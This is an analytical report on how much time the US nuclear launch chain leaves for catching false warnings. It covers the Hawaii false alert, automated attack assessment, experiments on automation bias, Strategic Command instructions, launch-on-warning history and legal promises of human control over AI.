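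Three warning officers heard the call on a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later reported hearing that it was not a drill, but not hearing the word "exercise", and believing the threat was real. The officer picked the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software asked "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the same wording it used for tests, and the officer clicked yes at 8:07.

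The other officers in the room knew that it was an exercise and could have caught the error, but the agency did not require a second person to confirm an alert, and only two minutes passed between the call and the click. The prepared templates made alerts quick to send and, in Wiley's view, easy to click through without reading the text carefully.

The first sign of trouble came at 8:08, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert. The rest of the morning went like this, by Wiley's account:

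| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false. |
| 8:10 | The director confirms to Pacific Command that there is no missile, which it already knows. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert. Equipment stops repeating it, but nobody receives an all-clear. |
| 8:13–8:26 | Staff contact county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public clog the phone lines. |
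| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter. |
| 8:24 | The governor shares it. He could not do so earlier because he did not know his Twitter password. |
| 8:27 | Staff meet to discuss sending a correction through the alert system. |
| 8:30 | They reach the federal emergency agency on the second attempt, and agree within 45 seconds on the type of message to use. |
| 8:31 | An official starts to create the correction. |
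| 8:45 | The correction goes out, 38 minutes after the alert. |

The agency needed about two minutes to recognize the error and another 36 to correct it by the same route. The delay came more from a lack of planning than from the equipment. The agency had spent months refining its checklist for missile drills but had never planned for a false alert, so for the first twenty minutes nobody met to discuss an official correction. Later in 2018, the FCC noted a similar gap in the federal rules, which required state plans to include procedures for sending emergency information but did not specify procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts.

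The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018), published that April, kept the figure of 38 minutes for the delay in correcting the false alert. The report concluded that reasonable state safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. By the end of January, the Hawaii agency had already begun requiring two officers to validate every alert and test, which slows the alarm slightly, and had written a template for corrections, which makes them much quicker to issue.

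US nuclear forces showed the same imbalance on 3 June 1980, when standing down took about ten times as long as recognizing that the warning was false.

The analogy with a launch order is limited, however. One confused officer could alert all of Hawaii, whereas a launch order requires the president, valid codes and several people at the launch end. The nuclear command centers also have permanent staff, frequent exercises and dedicated lines to one another, so they would probably start composing a cancellation much sooner than 20 minutes after discovering an error. Hawaii's mistake arose in a drill, so it isn't evidence of how well anyone would judge a false satellite report.

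The other important difference is that a missile crew cannot stop a missile if the cancellation arrives a minute after launch. The correction at 8:45 was very late, but people who received it could still leave their shelters.

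## Automating the assessment of an attack

Faster delivery can save at most five minutes, but on Blair's schedule, sixteen minutes pass before the president decides. Better software could cut the warning teams' three minutes of assessment to seconds, and might also shorten the calls and the briefing. Officers needed about three minutes to start doubting the false warnings of 1979 and 1980.

### What the software already does

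Computers have helped assess attacks since the 1950s. Hays describes how the SAGE air-defense network tracked aircraft from radar data, how the first missile-warning radars filtered out cluttered echoes, and how satellites of the 1970s automatically picked out a rocket's heat from the background.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe the present US system from public documents. Its software works roughly in this order:

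1. Satellites, radars and aircraft send their data to command centers, where signal-processing software looks for the marks of a missile launch, such as a strong heat source or a ballistic path.
2. If a reading passes a preset threshold, the software classifies it and raises an alert automatically.
3. Other software matches satellite detections with radar tracks and discards those that look false.
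4. From the object's speed and direction, the software calculates its path and where it will land.
5. A system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment combines the feeds and describes the apparent threat.
6. Decision-assistance software at NORAD and Strategic Command displays possible responses and their consequences.

Saltini and colleagues write that an alert requires two independent kinds of sensor. This can't apply to the first notice, which comes from the satellites well before the radars can detect anything. Hays thinks a signal from the current infrared satellites might be enough on its own to wake the president. The two-sensor rule more plausibly limits how much confidence officers may express in a warning.

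*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes present warning systems as "semi-automated", with operators still interpreting the output. The older software also mostly applies rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. A machine-learning system learns its rules from examples, and its designers may be unable to explain why it classified a particular signal as a missile.

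### In use, in development and on paper

No public source confirms that machine learning is part of the operational US nuclear warning system. According to Hays, the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put artificial intelligence into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

Some work on sensor data is funded. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Hays also mentions work on separating real threats from space debris and from reflected sunlight, which probably caused the false alarm Petrov received in 1983.

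*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes a request to industry from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. Proposals are due on 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into "confidence-scored alerts" within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. An analyst could approve each step, a person could merely supervise, or the alerts could feed directly into an automated process.

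This software is for space and missile threats in general, and Peck's account doesn't mention nuclear launch decisions. The same goes for Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defense shield. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers see a key role for AI in its command and control. But a missile-defense system and a nuclear command post watch for the same missiles, and most nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces. A tool bought to shoot down missiles could easily end up informing a judgment about whether to retaliate.

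The remaining uses are proposals or guesses. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to confirm threats faster, recommend courses of action "within moments" and continually revise the list of possible strikes as new intelligence arrives. Because much of the system is classified, they inferred this from official statements and other public documents. They considered it highly likely that the work had already begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That is weak evidence about missile warning, since a laboratory can test a model on research questions without anyone installing it at NORAD.

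A year later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited their 2024 analysis and found that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was still working on some nuclear uses, such as the cybersecurity of command systems, but was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This finding fits the public record better than Saltini and colleagues' inference does, though secret programs could change that conclusion.

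One obstacle is certification, the formal process of showing that a system will do exactly what it should in the nuclear chain, even under attack. Hays notes that the current infrared satellites are certified. The Pentagon is now adding large networks of cheaper satellites, which may contribute to nuclear warning without being certified. Nobody has settled how much weight their data should carry or how to certify AI that fuses it. Certification can keep an untested tool out of the official chain, but a duty officer could still see the tool's output on another screen.

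### Errors from outside the warning system

AI can affect an attack assessment even if it is not connected to a warning sensor. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and US forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force.

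Biddle considers this a near miss for nuclear war. That is hard to judge from outside, since an attempt to board a ship could have ended in many ways. But the incident shows that a person supervising a language model may pass on its mistake, and that others may start to act on it.

In Blair's account of the Cold War missile warning system, intelligence could substitute for a second kind of sensor. If it still can, a mistaken AI summary claiming that an enemy was preparing to launch could combine with a false satellite signal to produce high confidence that an attack was under way, without any radar detection. Scharre and Depp name intelligence analysis as one of the areas where the Pentagon is concentrating its use of AI, so AI errors could enter the launch chain this way even while nuclear AI itself remains a low priority.

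### One picture for every post

On 3 June 1980, officers had good reason to distrust their screens because each command post's screens showed a different number of incoming missiles. If one system had combined the data and sent every post the same picture, a fault in it would have given them all the same wrong number.

A shared picture can be more accurate than any separate feed and still let more false warnings through. Suppose two posts have separate feeds, and each mistakenly accepts 10% of false warnings. If their mistakes are independent, both accept the same false warning only 1% of the time. Now suppose both posts rely on one fused picture that shows 3% of false warnings as real. Each post makes fewer than a third as many mistakes, but three times as many false warnings get past both.

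The request that Peck describes would not remove the separate feeds. Officers could stop checking them anyway, because someone with three minutes and a clear fused display has little reason to open the raw data. They would then not see the kind of evidence that exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980, even though it would still be available.

The simulated attack of 1979 would be an especially hard case for a learning system. No recordings of a real nuclear attack exist, so engineers would have to train the software on test launches and simulations. Such software might well have classified the 1979 data as an excellent match for an attack. Direct sensor data could still have exposed the simulation, unless the simulated data had also entered the fusion system.

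Officers may also find it harder to trace how a machine reached its conclusion. In June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command could phone NORAD and ask whether any sensor had detected a launch. If a learned model has combined hundreds of signals, the person at NORAD may be able to repeat its conclusion but not explain it. Hays recommends that engineers build systems that can explain themselves, but warns that this may be difficult as AI becomes more capable. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

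### What a confidence score means

NORAD already sums up its judgment as no, medium or high confidence. A person chooses that rating, and the others on the call can ask that person why. An automated score of 97% looks more precise, but they would have nobody to question about it.

An officer could easily mistake the software's accuracy for the chance that an alert is real. At the rate of early 1980, the command posts would have held about 4,500 display conferences a year. Suppose software mistook one in a thousand of those harmless events for an attack, producing four or five false alerts a year. If a real attack happened once a century and the software always caught it, only about one alert in 450 would be real, even though the software was right 99.9% of the time.

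Designers could correct the score for how rare attacks are, but nobody knows the true rate. In a crisis the danger rises by an amount nobody can measure, so an officer would have to combine the machine's number with a political judgment. Agahi similarly argues that software may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to decide whether the launch is a threat.

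A high score could also arrive too early. Hays warns that automated speed might lead people to act without waiting for the sensors that should corroborate the first report. If the fused display showed 97% two minutes after a launch, an adviser might see little point in waiting another eight minutes or more for the radars.

### Experiments on automation bias

How much these problems matter depends on how readily people accept a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept it with too little checking. The opposite mistake, ignoring output that should be trusted, is called algorithm aversion.

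*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on both, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice said to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

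Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People seem to trust AI more once they know a little about it, then become more selective as they learn more.

Switching was also about 3.5 percentage points more common in the harder rounds, and slightly more common when the adviser was supposedly well tested. These figures include switches to both right and wrong answers, so they measure reliance, not error. The harder rounds came last and combined less time with a more obscured picture, so the results cannot isolate the effect of time pressure.

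Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. They compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages understate how often participants followed bad advice, because they include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that the cadets followed its advice 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, even though the picture contained enough information to show that the advice was bad.

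Military training may not explain the difference. In the practice rounds the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians only 52%, barely better than guessing, which gave the civilians good reason to take advice. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but it could reflect familiarity with AI. The civilians took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people, and the cadets took it three years later.

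Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That number probably exaggerates their distrust, because participants counted as following advice only if they switched answers, and those whose first answer was already correct had no reason to switch.

The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was not. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. The result also suggests that officers would trust a warning system more if it were certified, including when it fails.

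Time pressure has had a clearer effect in medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment on AI assistance in pathology, the study of diseased tissue. Participants relied significantly more on the AI's suggestions during a countdown, and the time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe. AI assistance still improved their overall performance and seemed to reduce the decline that time pressure caused in people working without it. The researchers note that a countdown is unrealistic for a clinic, where pressure comes from the number of cases. A countdown is much closer to what a warning crew faces.

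### What this says about warning crews

None of these experiments tested missile-warning officers. A cadet who has ten seconds alone with a picture cannot phone a colleague or check a second sensor, and a wrong answer does no serious harm. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose. Warning crews also work in teams, although a team might do little better than one officer if everyone trusted the same display for the same reason.

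Kahn and colleagues also tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on wrong advice. They could not test whether people miss something when a machine gives no alert. A warning crew, for example, might miss a real attack because the software had filtered it out.

Weapons crews under time pressure have relied too heavily on automation and have also wrongly disbelieved it. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving the US Patriot air-defense system, in which three people died. Errors in the system's automated tracking and identification contributed to the accidents, as did an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it, so keeping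 humans in charge did not prevent the error. Hays instead uses the case to illustrate the danger of automated speed.

The experiments and accidents make it likely that some officers would rely too much on a warning machine, particularly when time was short and the machine had a good reputation, but they don't provide a usable estimate of how often. Kahn and colleagues also quote a review which found that people make more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Officers might therefore scrutinize a better warning system less when it was wrong, even though it was wrong less often.

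### Fewer false warnings

Advocates of AI in early warning point out that machines have made people's job hard by producing so many false leads. If software had correctly ruled out nine in ten of the possible threats that officers dealt with in 1979 and early 1980, about one would have remained every five weeks. Agahi describes two ways software might do this, by comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles and by looking for unusual patterns in the readings that indicate a broken sensor. The second is particularly relevant because faulty equipment caused the June 1980 alarms.

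Automated assessment could help a great deal when time is shortest. By Barrett and colleagues' figures, a false warning of a submarine attack on the United States has a 40% chance of remaining unresolved when the president must decide. If better software halved the mean time to resolve an alarm, from 3.5 minutes to 1.75, that chance would fall to 16%. If the software also eliminated half of these false alarms before they reached anyone, the two changes together would cut the number left unresolved by about four-fifths. Additional human delay could not plausibly do as much, because a missile with a 12-minute flight leaves no time for it.

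That calculation assumes the software removes easy and difficult alarms equally. It would probably be best at the easy ones, such as familiar natural heat sources, which officers already dismiss quickly. The remaining alarms would be stranger on average, and the officers handling them would have less practice, because a good filter would eliminate most of the routine conferences.

### More time for the president

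Better warning could also give leaders more time. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarize the argument that a system that detects attacks earlier and more reliably lets leaders consider their response carefully. Hays similarly writes that well-designed AI could make the warning clearer, leaving time for longer conferences with more people.

Automated assessment works best when the warning is false. If software can show within two minutes that a signal came from sunlight or a faulty circuit, nobody needs to wake the president, and the deadline for a decision no longer matters. Every warning of a nuclear attack on the United States has been false, so most of the benefit would come from identifying false alarms.

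When the software instead supports the warning, the extra time is of limited use. If it cuts the three minutes of assessment to a few seconds and the other steps stay the same, the president hears the options at about minute 7 instead of minute 10, and has ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. But the radars still detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15, so the president would wait three to eight minutes for the second kind of evidence, compared with five at most on Blair's schedule. The president could use the extra three minutes to ask questions, but would also have more time to order a launch on satellite data alone.

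More satellites could provide some confirmation earlier. Hays describes new networks that will watch missiles from several orbits. A second satellite at a different angle would help rule out reflected sunlight, as the Soviet Union apparently found after Petrov's alarm. However, these satellites also detect heat, so they cannot fully replace radar. A fault in the software that processes all their data could also affect every satellite.

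### A machine that reports disagreement

Losing the separate feeds is a design choice, and engineers could choose to keep them. Software can compare every sensor and every command post's screen each second without fatigue. On 3 June 1980, a simple program could have detected almost at once that Strategic Air Command's computer was showing hundreds of missiles while the satellites and radars were showing none. It could have displayed the mismatch at the top of the screen and listed the sensors for the duty officer to ask about.

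NORAD's later software partly did this by comparing outgoing messages with their source data, although NORAD's first attempt to catch the fault automatically had failed within three days. Such a program can also fail along with the equipment it monitors if both depend on the same computer, so it would need its own connection to the sensors.

How the software reports a disagreement between sensors matters as much as whether it finds one. If the satellites strongly indicate an attack but working radars that should see the missiles show nothing, a system that averages the evidence might display a 50% chance of attack. That figure hides the most important fact, that one of the two must be wrong. Showing the two readings side by side would prompt the phone call that officers made in 1980, possibly sooner.

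The Defense Innovation Unit could buy either kind of system. It wants displays that operators can easily read, and it expects contractors to show significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing tools. Peck reports no requirement that the software show where its sources disagree.

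## Whether anyone planned the margin or decided to remove it

The idea of an unplanned margin depends on the claims that nobody designed the delay in the launch chain to catch errors and that nobody decides to remove it. These intentions are hard to establish because many offices have built the system in secret over seventy years. But officials write down their requirements, and some of those are now public.

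### A test for "unplanned"

A delay at a step in the launch chain was unplanned, at least in the sense that no rule protects it, if removing the delay without changing the step's result would not break any written requirement.

The test distinguishes a required step from the time it takes. The Air Force would break its own rules if it stopped crews from authenticating launch orders, but it might not if it gave them a machine that authenticated the orders in a second, as long as two officers still had to act. The table applies the test to the US launch chain, as far as public sources describe the rules.

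| Part of the chain | Does a rule require it? | Does a rule require it to take time? |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by radar as well as satellite | Yes | No, although the missile needs minutes to come within range |
| Warning conferences | Yes | No |
| The president's deliberation | No | No |
| Check of the president's identity | Yes | No |
| Authentication and launch by two officers | Yes | No |
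| Waiting interval for missile crews, late 1960s | Yes | Yes |
| A call to ask why an order has come | No | No |
| An officer's doubts about a warning | No | No |

The premise that nobody planned the margin is only partly right. Almost none of the delay was planned, and neither were the doubts that people voiced during it. But the most important checks made in that time, which exposed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, were planned, because they relied on separate sensors that people had designed.

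The test can miss a purpose that designers had in mind but never wrote down. Hays believes that engineers meant the electronic locks on nuclear weapons to slow a launch, but a rule that requires a code doesn't set a minimum time for entering it. Secret rules could also change some of the answers in the table.

The waiting interval is the one delay that was planned, but its purpose was not to add a safety margin. The National Security Archive (2019) has published a study by the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas among its documents on launch on warning. The company's analysts were surprised to find that Minuteman crews took 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out a launch command, when six minutes had once been enough. The Air Force had set the longer interval in its doctrine so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready.

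Blair told the Archive that the analysts were out of date. He said crews needed three minutes at most when he served in the early 1970s, though 11 minutes might have been the standard in the late 1960s. If he is right, about eight minutes of post-decision delay disappeared within a few years. The rule had preserved that time only as a side effect of keeping the crews together, so the Air Force could shorten the interval without anyone having to consider whether it also helped catch mistakes.

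### What Strategic Command measures

Two Strategic Command instructions, which the Nautilus Institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, give some idea of what the military counts. The institute's director, Peter Hayes, has analyzed both. (He is not the Peter Hays who wrote *On the Precipice*.)

The first is SI 526-01, issued in June 2020, which covers the testing of nuclear weapon systems. According to the Nautilus Institute, the armed services must estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid launch order and take every action needed to commit a weapon "within the system's required time limit". The limit covers the time from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon, including decoding, authentication and unlocking. Strategic Command also grades the radio link between its launch aircraft and the missile silos, with a connection rate of 99% graded green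 and anything below 96% graded red.

A crew's hesitation can only lower this estimate. A crew that finds a valid order strange and phones for an explanation has failed if the call takes it past the time limit. If a command center sends out a practice order as a real one, as Blair remembered from an exercise, and a crew notices, the estimate doesn't improve, because it covers only what crews do with valid orders.

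The services must also report every change in these procedures and how it affects the weapon system's ability to complete its mission. A change that saved a minute would probably look like an improvement in these reports, even if crews had been using that minute to spot bad messages.

A manual on weapons testing is an odd place to look for a count of caught errors. Staff in the Pentagon's separate nuclear surety program, which covers the safety, security and control of the weapons, may keep one.

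The second instruction, SI 534-16, is more relevant because it deals with missile warning itself. Strategic Command issued it in September 2011 and may have replaced it since. Hayes (2026) points out in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* that it sets different standards for two kinds of attack. Warning of a strategic attack, such as one on North America, has to be timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous". Warning of shorter-range missiles fired at forces in a region overseas has to be as fast as possible. These missiles arrive so soon that regional commanders adopted a strategy of "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports".

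For regional warning, then, officials did weigh speed against error, and they recorded their choice. This is the kind of decision that is missing according to the argument. Their choice applies to missiles that troops need to shelter from or shoot down, where a false alarm usually does little harm. But the same satellites and ground station supply both regional and national warning, and Hayes worries that a regional error could quickly spread to the national level.

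The instruction names two errors an operator can make. Releasing a report of a missile that does not exist is a "false report", which the operator's unit must cancel immediately. Failing to release a report of a real missile is a "mission failure". An operator who suspects a signal is false, checks it and correctly withholds the report has made neither error, so the case appears in neither count. Strategic Command could therefore know how many false reports were released without knowing how many its operators had prevented.

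Strategic Command also judges regional warning by ten measures of effectiveness, which it blacked out before releasing the document. Hayes thinks they relate to matters such as how long a report takes to reach everyone on the network, how much time then remains before impact, and how long it takes to get confirmation from a second kind of sensor. If he is right, Strategic Command does measure a verification step, but it judges that step by how quickly it is completed.

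One rule in the instruction does slow people down on purpose. In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to send a regional missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. This makes it harder to send one by accident. The second action probably adds about a second, and it would do little to stop an operator who sincerely believed a false signal, like the officer in Hawaii who clicked "yes". The site commander can drop the second action in a crisis or a war, when a false report might do the most harm.

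### The zero codes

A planned safeguard can also provide no protection in practice. Minuteman launch centers had a panel with eight wheels for entering the code that unlocked the missiles. According to Blair (2015), the code was 00000000 until 1977. The launch checklist required crews to check that all the wheels were at zero, after which one turn of a switch unlocked the missiles.

The Air Force denied this in a document it prepared for Congress, saying that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. In the 1973 edition, the wheels are set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist from that time has no step for entering any other code. A step for entering an unlock code first appears in the March 1978 edition.

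Blair has much the stronger case in this dispute, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) history for 1977 also supports him. In the passage he quotes, SAC's historian explains that SAC needed to remove the code from the launch centers and install panels that would work only with a code sent in the launch order. The historian does not mention zeros, but the crews must have had everything they needed to unlock the missiles before this change.

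The locks guarded against unauthorized launches, not against a genuine order based on a false warning, so setting their codes to all zeros did not reduce the safety margin. SAC finally installed working codes because it planned to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. It wanted to save money by having fewer launch officers, who would then work more frequent shifts. Blair writes that officers had been sleeping on duty all along. This broke the rule that two qualified people must watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls, but the Air Force had ignored the violations.

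A written safeguard had thus worn away through habit, without anyone deciding to give it up, and nothing had replaced it. When SAC wanted to allow the naps officially, it had to consider what the second officer's attention had been preventing, and it paid for new equipment to compensate.

### How time could disappear without a decision

Automation could remove time from the launch chain with little notice, just as the naps removed the second officer's attention. Buyers usually specify speed as a number, such as 15 seconds to deliver a launch order or five seconds to produce an alert from sensor data. No published requirement sets a minimum time for people to question a warning. An engineer who saves 30 seconds therefore meets a target and breaks no requirement, even if people have less time to question a warning.

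Small savings can add up. In a hypothetical case, people have 8 minutes to find an error and need a mean of 4, so 14% of errors survive. Five offices each replace one piece of equipment, and each replacement takes 30 seconds from the time available. An office that considered only its own upgrade would calculate that the share of surviving errors had risen from 14% to 15%, which most people would accept for a more reliable system. Together, the five upgrades raise it to 25%. (This assumes that the leader decides as soon as the question arrives.)

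The division of responsibility for the US chain makes this plausible. Strategic Command formally leads the effort to modernize the chain, but Hays writes that too many responsibilities still belong to other organizations. A 2010 Pentagon contract notice, quoted by the Nautilus Institute, called the chain "a patchwork of disparate systems" with no single operating system or programming language.

Even the people in charge may not know which old features matter. In 2019 John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had never lost contact with the nuclear forces in more than two years of command. He was concerned that he could not really explain why the system was so reliable, because engineers had built it with many different pathways fifty years earlier. A program office replacing one part of that system would also find it hard to tell whether a slow step was useful.

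There is some central control, however. SI 534-16 makes one Strategic Command office responsible for keeping "strict control" over the design and procedures of the missile-warning system, using review boards that examine changes. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2026 HASC NDAA Fact Sheet* (2025), the House Armed Services Committee also told the secretary of defense to report by the end of 2025 on plans to integrate AI into nuclear command and control. Either the office or the committee could notice that human delay was shrinking, but only if someone asked it to track that delay.

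The military has also added a check when it knew one was missing, as SAC did in June 1980. Documented cases of automation removing minutes that nobody had considered are much harder to find. The shortened crew interval comes closest, and there is no evidence that automation caused it. Automation could plausibly remove time this way, but so far that is mostly an inference from what officials measure and how they divide the work.

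### The choice of launch on warning

Critics of the argument can reply that US officials chose speed deliberately, after years of debate in which the danger of false warnings came up again and again. The National Security Archive's documents on launch on warning show how that happened. (Many of the documents call it launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined in the same way during the Cold War.)

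At first, many officials rejected the idea of launching missiles on warning of an attack. In 1960 a planning board of the National Security Council doubted that the United States should fire missiles it could not recall "solely on the basis of information received from a warning system". A witness remembered Robert McNamara, President John F. Kennedy's secretary of defense, furiously telling a general that the country would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to avoid doing so. In 1969 Richard Nixon's White House called launch on warning "dangerous and irresponsible" because half of the initial reports from one type of radar were false.

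In 1968, SAC's planners worried that Soviet submarines might explode warheads over the missile fields to keep the Minuteman missiles in their silos. They thought "fire on warning" was the best military answer, but it was politically unacceptable. They expected the objections to fade as warning systems improved and the procedures for reaching a presidential decision became more "streamlined". SAC would also need to change its safety rules and the crews' checklists to ensure a quick launch.

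New satellites went into service in the early 1970s, and the argument shifted towards deterrence. Supporters reasoned that Soviet leaders would see little point in attacking missile silos that might be empty when their warheads arrived. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence but objected to depending on it. The study said the president could decide within a few minutes to retaliate, but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

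Defense Secretary Harold Brown then approved work on an option of this kind as an "interim measure designed to strengthen deterrence", to be ready in 1981 or 1982. A version that used only Minuteman missiles entered the US war plan earlier, on 1 October 1979.

William Odom, the White House military aide, wanted it taken out again. He wrote that the warning system was "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the US missile silos was under way, and that the US missiles would mostly hit empty Soviet silos. The Archive doubts that his memo went further than his boss, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A few weeks later, NORAD's screens showed large numbers of simulated missiles.

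In 1981 Pentagon officials studied whether the chain could carry out the option. In one scenario, the first attacks on command posts and communications came 3.5 minutes after the first submarine missile broke the surface. No combination of equipment and procedures could assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. The Archive considers this problem an important motive for the Reagan administration's later improvements in command and communications.

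This history shows that the launch chain was made fast deliberately. Several administrations wanted the option to launch before warheads arrived, and they knew that a false warning could lead to disaster. Choosing a deadline of a few minutes also meant choosing, at least implicitly, to leave little time for finding errors.

The practice of launch on warning may have come before the decision to adopt it. In 1970 Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, said he hoped no administration would ever adopt such a strategy. Yet Blair recalls rehearsing it about a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, at least five years before the option entered the war plan, and he describes "the whole force and command system" as geared to that timing. The forces apparently became able to launch on warning gradually, and officials then had to decide what to do with that ability.

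Outsiders also had no say in the choice. Analysts at RAND, a research organization that advised the Air Force, supported developing the ability to launch on warning in 1975 but argued against declaring it as policy, because opponents would call it dangerous. The Pentagon planned to demonstrate it by launching a Minuteman missile from California in response to a satellite warning, then cancelled the test, perhaps because it was too controversial. Under Reagan's directive on nuclear weapons, the United States would not "rely on" launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure of what it would do. That ambiguity may well have helped to deter an attack, but it made it much harder to debate publicly the time available for checking a warning.

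In the documents that the Archive describes, officials argued over whether the president should have to decide within minutes, but there is no sign that they decided how much of the available time duty officers should have to compare sensors or message staff should have to reread an order. Those staff had whatever time the equipment and the missile flight left them. Officials did choose the deadline, so the claim that nobody decides is too strong, but nobody has publicly chosen how much checking should fit inside it.

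Later presidents left the posture unchanged, although George W. Bush had warned as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks" of an accidental launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack.

### What the promises of human control cover

Governments have since made several promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. These promises would protect the margin only if they covered the people between the sensor and the president, or between the president and the missile, and guaranteed those people some time.

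The United States and China made the narrowest promise. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could keep that promise with a fully automated warning system, as long as a person made the final choice. Even a broader promise to involve a human in every military decision made with AI would not settle how many people must check a warning or how long they should have.

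US law goes further, but mainly for the steps after the president's decision. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, excerpted in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards and names three: the functioning of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

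Supporters have tended to describe the section in terms of the final decision. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, emphasizes that final authorization stays under human control. Nextgov/FCW's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD's AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats it as the same policy that Biden and Xi agreed on in Lima. The section's wording protects the people who carry out an order more than these descriptions suggest. It would clearly rule out replacing the missile crews with a machine, but it probably wouldn't prevent replacing the staff who write the message, if crews still had to turn the keys, or cutting the crews' two minutes to one.

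The section gives no such protection to the people who assess a warning. Congress opens it by welcoming AI as an opportunity to strengthen the security of early warning networks, and Encode confirms that the policy allows AI in early warning. Most of the useful delay comes before the president's decision, so the law protects human action where it is least likely to catch a false warning.

Strategic Command's commitment has the widest scope. In the March 2025 statement that Hays quotes, Anthony Cotton promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" should include the attack assessment, so the promise should keep at least one intermediate person in the chain. But Strategic Command decides which actions are critical, and one officer approving a machine's conclusion in two seconds would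 satisfy the wording. The promise is also a commander's policy, which a successor could change without a vote in Congress.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the defense act for fiscal year 2027 that would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If enacted, the ban would be stricter than section 1638, which uses "should not", but narrower, because it would cover only the final decision.

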